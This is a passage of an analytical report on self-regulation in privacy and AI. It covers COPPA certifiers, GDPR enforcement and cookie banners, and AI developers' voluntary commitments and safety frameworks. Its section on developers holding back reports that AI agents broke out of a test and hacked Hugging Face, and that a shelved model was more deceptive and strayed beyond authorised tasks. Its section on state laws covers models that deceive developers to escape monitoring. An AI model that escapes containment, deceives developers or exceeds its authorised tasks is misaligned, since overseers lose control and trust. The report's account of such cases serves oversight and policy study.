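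The study has two weaknesses. Edelman disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. More importantly, SiteAdvisor penalised sites for sending too many emails or bundling advertising software, which TRUSTe's rules did not forbid, so a site could comply with TRUSTe's code and still fail SiteAdvisor's test. The study shows that the seal was a poor guide to what users would probably regard as good conduct, but it does not show how many members broke TRUSTe's own rules.

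TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings and called its processes rigorous. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. It also said that two of the four untrustworthy sites Edelman had named no longer held its seal, which Edelman (2006) accepted. These facts are relevant to admission but provide little evidence of what members did afterwards.

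The FTC later accused TRUSTe of skipping about 1,000 annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications*. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case in 2014, or roughly $200 for each review it allegedly skipped. It had charged some customers almost $8,000 a year. If a proper review took even a day of an expert's time, TRUSTe could have saved more by skipping the reviews than it paid in the settlement, though the publicity may have cost it more.

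Adverse selection may also explain part of the result for children's apps. Suppose a careless developer faces a 4% yearly chance of a $1 million penalty, and certification halves that chance, saving it an expected $20,000 a year. A careful developer with a 0.1% chance of the same penalty would save only $500, and may decide that certification isn't worth the fee. The careful developer might still join to reassure parents or get advice, so it's unclear from theory alone which kind of company is more likely to seek certification.

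### New duties for certifiers

The FTC's one severe sanction against certifiers was to withdraw its approval. PogoWasRight's *Aristotle removed from list of FTC-approved children's privacy self-regulatory programs* records that Aristotle was the first certifier to leave the approved list in two decades. Reyes and colleagues had found only one app certified by Aristotle, and it sent no personal data during their test, so their study would not have singled out Aristotle.

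In April 2025 the FTC published new duties that let it watch certifiers more closely:

- Certifiers had to publish lists of their members and of each certified website or service by 21 July 2025, and must update them every six months.
- Their annual reports to the FTC must name every member and any that have left. The reports must also describe the certifier's business model, include complaints about breaches of the guidelines, and explain how it decides whether to discipline a member.
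- From 2028 they must report every three years on the technology they use to assess members.

Certifiers mostly welcomed the lists. PRIVO's *Understanding new COPPA amendments* argues that weak programmes undermine the whole system, and notes that PRIVO had called for more transparency for years. Good certifiers benefit when parents and regulators can tell them apart from lax ones.

The FTC refused to make certifiers publish their assessments of individual members. It argued that the assessments could contain confidential information, and that certifiers might stop recording problems if the public could read them. The concern is reasonable, but parents can now see which services are certified without learning how well they did in the review. The annual reports also need not mention a breach that a member fixed promptly without formal discipline, so a member could commit a new breach every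 year without the reports mentioning any of them. The FTC can still ask to see the assessments, which certifiers must keep for three years.

The FTC also declined to add rules on conflicts of interest, deciding that better reporting would be enough. One commenter had objected that some certifiers sell advice to the companies they assess, and another that every certifier gains from having more members. The ESRB denied that the system creates inherent conflicts, and CARU replied that it charges members only for the review. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests a stronger remedy that the new rule doesn't include, in which the FTC would assign certifiers to companies and recheck some of their work.

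The amendments raised the standard that every certifier must apply. The old rule let operators keep children's data only as long as "reasonably necessary", and some commenters feared that companies would read this as permission to keep it indefinitely. The new rule forbids indefinite retention and requires operators to publish a deletion timetable. The FTC refused Epic Games' request for an exception to preserve players' scores and purchases, and kidSAFE's request for one for products with lifetime subscriptions.

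A chatbot company that applied the keep-everything code to children's conversations would now break the rule, whichever certifier it chose. Companies still decide how long they need to keep data for their own purposes, so their limits may differ widely. But certifiers had to submit revised guidelines by 22 October 2025, so a single change to the statutory rule reached every programme within six months of publication, and no certifier could attract members by keeping the old standard.

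Operators had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the amendments, according to Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement* (2026). The membership lists, the main public result so far, do not show how certified services treat children's data, but they make it easier to find out. Researchers who repeat the app tests can now start from complete lists instead of searching the web for seals.

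## How evenly regulators have enforced data principles under the GDPR

The American schemes suffered mainly from weak inspection. The GDPR ought to do better, because it has applied one set of principles across the EU since May 2018, and independent authorities can enforce them with large fines. Compliance should therefore be at least as consistent under the GDPR as under any other statutory principles.

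### From principle to fine

The principles in Article 5 of the GDPR require organisations to handle personal data lawfully, fairly and openly. Organisations must collect it for specified purposes, collect no more than those purposes require, keep it accurate and secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. They must also be able to show that they comply. An organisation that breaks these principles risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

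Each member state has at least one authority, but a company that operates across borders deals mainly with one, under a system called the *one-stop shop*. IAPP's *EU lawmakers announce deal on cross-border GDPR enforcement procedures* describes how the authorities share a case:

1. The authority in the country of the company's main EU establishment leads the investigation.
2. It consults the authorities in other affected countries on a draft decision.
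3. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the authorities sit, can settle the dispute with a binding decision.

The lead authority then issues the final decision, which the company can challenge in court. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so every national regulator can act against it separately.

The one-stop shop spares companies dozens of parallel investigations. It also means that a user in Poland may depend on a regulator in Dublin.

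### Counting reject buttons

Outsiders can quite easily measure whether websites comply with the GDPR on cookie consent. Websites need visitors' consent before they store cookies, the small files that track people for advertising. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, which regulators have generally taken to mean that refusing must be as easy as accepting.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the consent banners on 680 popular British websites in September 2019. All the sites used ready-made banners from one of the five leading consent platforms, and only 11.8% met a minimal set of legal requirements. In a separate experiment with 40 people, removing the reject button from the banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, so sites that sell advertising have a good reason to hide the button.

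The newest large audit, *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026), covers six years and 30 countries. It replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites and used software to find and classify their banners. Of the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, 73 (2.9%) let visitors both accept and reject cookies in September 2018, and 760 (30.7%) did in September 2024.

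This is a large improvement, but more than two-thirds of the sites still failed a basic test. The true figure may be worse. The software missed about a third of the banners that lacked a reject button, and it counted a button on any page of the banner, even if visitors had to search for it. On the other hand, the archives recorded the sites from American addresses, and some sites may show Americans a simpler banner. The upward trend is therefore more reliable than the exact level. (One of the researchers works for CNIL, France's data regulator, whose enforcement comes out well.)

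Compliance also varied greatly between countries. In September 2024, 40 of the 66 Danish sites had a reject button, compared with 12 of the 85 Bulgarian ones. The same principle had applied in both countries for six years, so a common principle does not by itself produce uniform compliance.

The regulators also disagree about what the principle requires. France's CNIL penalised Google and Meta because their banners did not offer "reject" on the same page as "accept". Dimova and colleagues quote Italian guidance under which a visitor's first action on the banner may signal consent but "may never consist in refusing such consent". A company with sites in both countries could adopt the design one regulator prefers and displease the other.

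### What changed the banners

CNIL announced its decision against Google on 31 December 2021. By March 2022, 16% more French sites complied, and a further 22% did by September. Dimova and colleagues found no similar rise after CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in 2020, or after the March 2021 deadline for companies to follow it.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a website has a million visitors a year and earns €0.10 more from each one who accepts tracking. Hiding the reject button brings in about 220,000 extra acceptances, worth €22,000. If the fine would be €100,000, the owner profits from hiding the button unless the yearly chance of a fine is above 22%. A widely reported fine changes this calculation by making the owner think a penalty is more likely, whereas guidance only explains what the law requires.

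Across 23 countries, the share of sites with a reject button correlated more strongly with whether the regulator had published guidance (0.62) than with the number of cookie cases (0.42). Guidance statistically accounts for about 38% of the variation between countries, and the number of cases for about 18%. But public concern about privacy may lead to both an active regulator and careful websites, so these correlations don't establish that regulators changed what websites did. The French comparison avoids that problem, though banners elsewhere also improved in 2022, so CNIL's actions can't explain all of the improvement in France.

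Complaints from outside government also worked. In May 2021 the campaign group noyb complained about 500 websites that used the consent platform OneTrust, and by August 42% of them had fixed the problems. Among all OneTrust sites in the audit, the share with a reject button rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022.

Nouwens and colleagues had suggested that regulators concentrate on the platforms, since a few companies supply so many banners. By 2024, three of them had 62% of the market. The audit found that the platforms had done little to improve compliance and that website owners had made most of the changes. In 2024, 55% of sites using the platform Cookiebot had a reject button, compared with 27% of sites with their own banners and 13% of those using Cookies Consent. Regulators usually act against the website owner, so a platform faces little risk in offering an unlawful design.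 There was a similar problem in American children's apps, where developers had to switch on the privacy setting in advertising software.

### Counting fines

EU data protection authorities differ widely in how often they impose fines. According to noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), which analyzes official statistics from 2018 to 2023, only 1.3% of cases before these authorities ended in a fine. The table shows the share for each of the ten countries that also have figures in Dimova and colleagues' work on cookies, alongside those figures.

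| Country | Sites with a reject button, 2024 | Cookie cases | Cookie fines | Share of all GDPR cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 44% | 5 | €1.1 million | 0.21% |
| Slovakia | 43% | None found | None found | 6.84% |
| France | 42% | 43 | €645 million | 0.10% |
| Ireland | 40% | 4 | €225 million | 0.26% |
| Croatia | 28% | 5 | €133,000 | 2.54% |
| Sweden | 27% | 9 | €7 million | 0.25% |
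| Netherlands | 26% | 14 | €1.2 million | 0.03% |
| Greece | 21% | 4 | €440,000 | 2.65% |
| Poland | 20% | 2 | €40,000 | 0.18% |
| Bulgaria | 14% | None found | None found | 4.19% |

The share of cases that end in a fine is a poor guide to compliance. Bulgaria's authority fined organisations about forty times as often as France's, yet Bulgarian websites were only a third as likely to have a reject button. France imposed few but heavy fines, on well-known companies. An authority that receives thousands of minor complaints will also have a low fine rate, however strict it is. The cookie cases come from noyb's wiki, so a gap in the record may only mean that nobody wrote the case up.

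In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67% said a fine against their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 62% said the same of a fine against another organisation. These are opinions, and noyb campaigns for more fines, but the evidence from the French banners is consistent with them.

Regulators also differ in money and staff. noyb's *Budget cuts paralyse Austrian DPA* reports that Austria's authority had 53 employees and 19 temporary interns in 2024 to protect nine million people, and that the government then cut its budget for 2026. EDRi's *Budget cuts incapacitate Austrian DPA* (2025) reports that the authority received 3,813 complaints in 2024, or about 72 per employee, and issued 62 fines. Two campaign groups have asked the European Commission to act against Austria for underfunding it. Already in 2021, only 14% of the EU's authorities thought they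 had enough staff, according to JD Supra's *EDPB Reports on EU Data Protection Authorities' Resources and Enforcement Actions*.

A larger budget does not always lead to more fines. The Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years to almost €37 million, but it imposed less than €2 million in fines in 2023. The Austrian authority's staff were overworked, yet Austria had the second-highest share of sites with a reject button in 2024. Some of that may be spillover from Germany and France, since websites and consent platforms work across borders.

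Courts may overturn even large fines. European authorities imposed about €1.2 billion in fines in 2025, nearly the same as in 2024, according to DLA Piper (2026). But courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in fines announced since 2018, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The largest fine annulled so far is €746 million against Amazon, which a Luxembourg court cancelled in March 2026. The court agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR but found that the regulator had not considered whether the company was negligent.

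### Ireland's authority and its critics

Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most of the biggest cases. Its critics call it slow and lenient. *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023) calculates that the other authorities, voting in the EDPB, had overruled 75% of its decisions in EU-level cases because they wanted tougher action. They had overruled only one other country, once. Ireland would attract more objections because it handles more large cases than any other country, but that can't explain why such a high share of its decisions were overruled.

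Some cases have taken years. PPC Land reports that in January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the Irish authority for refusing to investigate a complaint about Meta. The complaint dated from 25 May 2018, the first day the GDPR applied. Critics also object that one of Ireland's three commissioners, appointed in 2025, had spent nearly eight years at Meta.

Ireland has nonetheless imposed far more in fines than any other country, an average of €476 million a year from 2018 to 2023. The campaign group noyb replies that its two biggest cases against Meta had to go to the EDPB before the Irish authority fined the company a total of almost €1.6 billion, and that without this sum "there's not much left". That is an exaggeration, since the average implies a total of nearly €2.9 billion over six years, and well over €1 billion would remain. Noyb's more serious complaint is that companies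 had paid only 0.6% of the fines, with billions under appeal.

The EU has tried to speed up cross-border cases with a new law, Regulation 2025/2518. It gives all authorities the same procedure for complaints and investigations, with deadlines at each stage, as Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* explains. Simpler cases should take no more than 12 months, according to CADE's *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement*. The law has been in force since January 2026 but applies only to cross-border cases that begin after 2 April 2027. It should reduce the worst delays, but it does not give Austria's authority more staff, and an authority could meet a deadline by investigating less.

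Besides conducting formal inquiries, the Irish authority tries to prevent violations. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies show the authority new products before launch and it tries to influence the design. Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission's 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) reports that the authority dealt with about 180 AI products and services from 2021 to 2025. According to the same report, it made recommendations on 59% of AI launches in 2024 and 2025, and 95% of launches went ahead without delay from its involvement.

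The last figure could mean that companies fixed problems promptly or that the authority rarely insisted on anything expensive. The authority's recommendations are not binding, and it does not certify that a product complies with the GDPR. This leaves it free to investigate later, but also means that other companies can't treat a launch as a ruling on what the law allows.

### Training data

The Irish authority can back its voluntary process with court action. In 2024 it went to court over X's use of personal data to train the AI model Grok, according to William Fry's *DPC AI Report Part 1* (2026). The same year it examined Meta's plan to train a language model on its users' data. It found that Meta's notices were confusing and that people had difficulty with the objection form, and Meta paused the training.

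AI agents can now connect to a person's email and messages, and several companies planned to train their models on what the agents found there. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) announced that these companies had committed not to do so. The Commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR, partly because the people who wrote to the user would probably never know about it. Several companies have also agreed not to train on especially sensitive data, such as health records, but discussions about that data continue.

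If the companies keep these promises, the authority will have protected millions of people within weeks, which no fine has done. But it did not name the companies, so the public has to rely on the authority to check their conduct. Competitors outside the discussions also have only a short statement, not a reasoned decision they could study or challenge.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, punished OpenAI formally. It banned ChatGPT's processing of Italians' data in March 2023, after a leak, and lifted the ban in April when OpenAI agreed to cooperate. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Among other breaches, the Garante held that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training its models before it started, and had no system for checking users' ages.

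On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could open a case. But on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its only EU establishment. The judge held that because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision, it should then have sent the case to Ireland. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. The judge found no legal basis for treating those violations separately and noted that other authorities had transferred their files.

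The judge annulled the only GDPR fine against the launch of a generative AI system. He or she did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. As of June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court.

Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish what a foreign developer does before it sets up in the EU. The Irish authority's power comes from the company's establishment in Ireland, which came after the conduct. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek opened a genuine office in one country before any of them reached a decision, all twelve cases would have to move to the new lead authority there, which might lack power over conduct that had already ended.

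The judge also had a reasonable concern that twelve authorities could reach twelve different conclusions about the same model. But a rule that lets a company end a nearly finished investigation by opening an office makes the outcome depend on when the office opens. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the matter. For now, the Italian case has not settled when developers may train models on personal data.

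### Codes that add to the principles

Article 40 of the GDPR lets industry associations write some of the detail missing from its principles. An association can draft a code specifying how the principles apply and submit it to a regulator for approval, but the code cannot relax the principles.

Under Article 41, reproduced in *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*, a body with relevant expertise that is accredited by the regulator can monitor whether members follow the code. The regulator keeps all its own powers. Members can cite the code as evidence that they comply with the GDPR, but they get no safe harbour like the one for American children's services.

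Few industries have drawn up codes of conduct under the GDPR. The first two codes covering several countries, both for cloud computing, reached the EDPB for an opinion only in May 2021, three years after the GDPR took effect (EDPB, 2021). The official register, EDPB's *Codes of conduct*, had 39 entries in August 2026, but some of those are requirements for accrediting monitoring bodies, so the number of approved codes is lower. The codes listed in the register's Czech edition, EDPB's *Kodexy chování*, range from one for cloud infrastructure, monitored by an arm of the accountancy firm EY, to one for Danish parish councils.

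As in Australia, companies probably saw too little benefit to justify the effort of writing a code. There is also no good evidence on whether members of GDPR codes treat data better than other companies do. Nobody appears to have tested them the way researchers tested certified children's apps.

In Britain, regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, to prepare a code on the use of personal data in AI and automated decisions, including a part on children's data. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) expects it to have the same legal weight as the existing code on children's data. Courts must take it into account where it is relevant, and so must the ICO when enforcing the law. Companies that ignore the code will find it harder to defend themselves, though their legal duties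 still come from the statute.

Research by the ICO suggests that a code is needed, although the code is not due to take effect until 2027. The ICO found that many employers with automated recruitment tools were probably letting software reject candidates without meaningful human involvement, and that several did not realise or admit this. Clearer rules should help employers who have misunderstood the law, but the French experience with cookies suggests that the ICO will also have to fine some of those who leave decisions to the software to save money.

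## AI developers' voluntary commitments and self-written safety frameworks

Data protection authorities have a statute to enforce, but until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, American AI developers were bound mainly by their own promises on severe risks. They made some of these promises to governments and wrote others into safety frameworks that they could revise.

### Scoring promises to the White House

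In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included *red-teaming* their models (attacking them to find weaknesses) and protecting their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company whose models never surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4 had promised very little.

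In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model weights. Two researchers answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues. Two people guessing at random would agree on about 240, so the commitments left a lot to interpretation.

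The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50% each, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI scored between 37% and 47%, and Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
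| Mark AI-made sound and images | 92% | 84% among the eight companies that make them |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | Every company reported what its models can do |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with government |
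| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the White House's list |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand the technology |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

(The study gives two averages for model weights because its text awards Palantir no marks and its results table awards full marks.)

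A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, though it may have done so. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may have good reason not to describe it publicly. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

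The study also doesn't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores reflect which companies were already careful more than what the pledges achieved. They are still good evidence that the 16 companies made nearly identical promises but disclosed very different amounts about keeping them.

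### Who kept the Seoul promise

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework for managing severe risks, a promise that is easier for outsiders to check. Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counts twelve companies that have published such a framework.

The latest list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that six signatories still had no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 2026, also found that Mistral and Z.ai had published no framework two years after signing.

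Nine months after the summit, a watchdog found that most signatories had not fully kept their promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta and xAI were among them, but both have since published frameworks.

Two assessments found weaknesses in developers' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve frameworks and found a median of about 18%. It calculated that a company that adopted the best practices of every competitor would score 54%. Many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine developers. The highest grade they gave for a safety framework was a B−, for Anthropic.

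### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and many others resemble it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the process is roughly this:

1. The company names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous. One such *capability threshold* is the ability to give significant help to people with basic scientific training who want to make a chemical or biological weapon.
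2. It tests its models for those capabilities.
3. When a model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards. For this weapons threshold, they include programs that block dangerous questions and answers, and tighter security around the model's weights.
4. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.
5. The company may change any of this. Its board approves revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's public mission, and Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect.

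No public body has to approve a revision.

The tests often fail to give a clear answer. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before a trial finishes.

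It can also be unclear who has the authority to stop a release. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisory group, and that outsiders can't tell which of Google DeepMind's internal bodies could halt a release against the executives' wishes. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the release decision, so a company with a similar framework could cross every threshold without breaking a commitment.

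### Moving the threshold

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety framework up to July 2026. Anthropic's revisions are easier to study than its competitors' because it keeps a public log of them, so this count is not evidence that Anthropic revises its framework more often.

At least one revision followed a breach. Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The next version of its safety policy allowed six months. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that rushing makes tests worse and that the lapse posed minimal risk.

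Anthropic made another revision just before it had to meet the standard. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security rules for its next level of safeguards, so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. About a week later it announced that the safeguards were in place. Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, welcomed the safeguards but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic explained that the main danger was large numbers of users getting round the model's restrictions, and that few employees would be capable of theft. That may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would have met the old rule.

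In February 2026, Anthropic's framework required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own if the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold, but conceded that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

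Two weeks later it abolished the threshold. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the replacement matched what had been the next level up, a model that could squeeze two years of AI progress into one. Nobody has shown that a model breached the old standard, and after 24 February none could. (Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which it had promised separately.)

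In July Anthropic clarified that its new threshold is crossed only if the overall rate of AI progress rises. If progress would otherwise have slowed to half its former speed, and AI tools doubled it, the rate would be unchanged and the threshold would not be crossed. Crossing it can oblige the company to let outsiders review its risk assessment.

### Dropping the promise to pause

The February rewrite also removed the framework's most important promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the new version, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors, and separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry that it won't promise to adopt alone. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model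 in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer pauses and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It adds that unclear test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, that governments had moved slowly, and that some safeguards are beyond any single company. It cites the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

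Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The blogger thezvi replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has given up hard barriers to release and will rely on arguments that it considers reasonable.

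Williams and Freund think that Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks now that it has dropped its commitment to pause. But they had doubted that it would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that the company would not follow. They add that no existing safeguard became weaker, and that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed an expensive threshold. In place of that commitment, Anthropic now publishes regular *Risk Reports*, which explain why it decided to go ahead with its models.

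A better-drafted framework would probably have faced the same competitive pressure, which is why Thomas argues for rules that bind every developer. Anthropic comes close to accepting this argument in the policy, which says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge their safety arguments.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

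### When developers held back

Developers have also accepted delays to their own work for the sake of safety. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the top level in its framework, in a forthcoming model called Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. The journalist Seetharaman reports that OpenAI had also stopped much of its model development for two weeks after its AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

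The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The model had reached the critical level, and OpenAI had strengthened the protections against harmful hacking. The framework seems to have changed how OpenAI released the model, but it did not stop the release.

OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and cancelled its October release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

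This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes obey its own standard when that means giving up a product launch. It is weaker evidence about how developers handle risks to strangers, because customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. American chemical companies likewise reduced accidents at their own plants under a voluntary code, but the code did not reduce pollution downwind. One cancelled release also doesn't show how often companies release models that fall short of their standards.

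### Three state laws

State legislatures have started to turn these frameworks into legal duties. Under SB 53, California can penalise a large developer for breaking the framework it wrote, and the developer itself chooses the level of safety that framework requires. The law also protects whistleblowers.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

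The rules on reporting incidents are stricter than those on frameworks because they don't depend on what a company has promised. According to the Future of Life Institute, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, so the statutes add a duty that its own rules lacked.

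However, the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The agents that hacked Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so unless they also deceived OpenAI in this way, the company could argue that it had nothing to report.

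### Does the law reward vague promises?

Laws like SB 53 may reward companies for promising the same thing less clearly, as well as for promising less. Suppose a developer releases four models a year, with a 10% chance each time that commercial pressure will lead it to skip a safety test. Suppose also that the state can prove 80% of these breaches if the developer's framework names the tests, but only 5% if it promises only "appropriate testing". If each proven breach brings a $1 million fine, the developer would pay an average of $320,000 a year under the precise framework and $20,000 under the vague one.

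A company therefore saves $300,000 by making the vague promise, which is 0.06% of the revenue of the smallest company that New York's law covers. A company would be unlikely to rewrite its framework for that. But a fine this small would also fail to deter a profitable breach, and if legislators raised it a hundredfold, the reward for vague drafting would also grow a hundredfold.

Frameworks were also vague before the laws. The study that put the typical framework at about 18% appeared in December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. As the legal deadlines approached, five large developers published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute found that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. The laws may have made frameworks longer but not much more precise.

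Companies can also keep their ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. It calls the safety goals that accompany the policy "not hard commitments". Anthropic doesn't list legal risk among its reasons for rewriting the policy. The statutes define catastrophic risk differently, which could explain the separate documents, although a cautious lawyer would also have recommended separating them to limit legal risk.

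An early dispute shows how much a framework's wording can matter. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI had written the framework and could amend it. Fortune reported that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were required only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods.

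Publication, by contrast, encourages developers to write more detailed frameworks. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the institute's index after publishing a more detailed framework. Publication probably helps most with companies that care about their reputation for safety. For other companies, somebody would need the power to reject a vague framework, as the approving agency has in Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation. Illinois's auditors could help if they judge whether a framework is adequate, and not only whether the developer followed it.

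### Assessors inside the companies

Some developers have allowed outside review without being legally required to. Anthropic's framework requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information. People within Anthropic's governance decide whether both conditions are met. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see almost the whole report and may publish their disagreements, but not confidential details (Anthropic's earlier text gives a model's size and architecture as examples).

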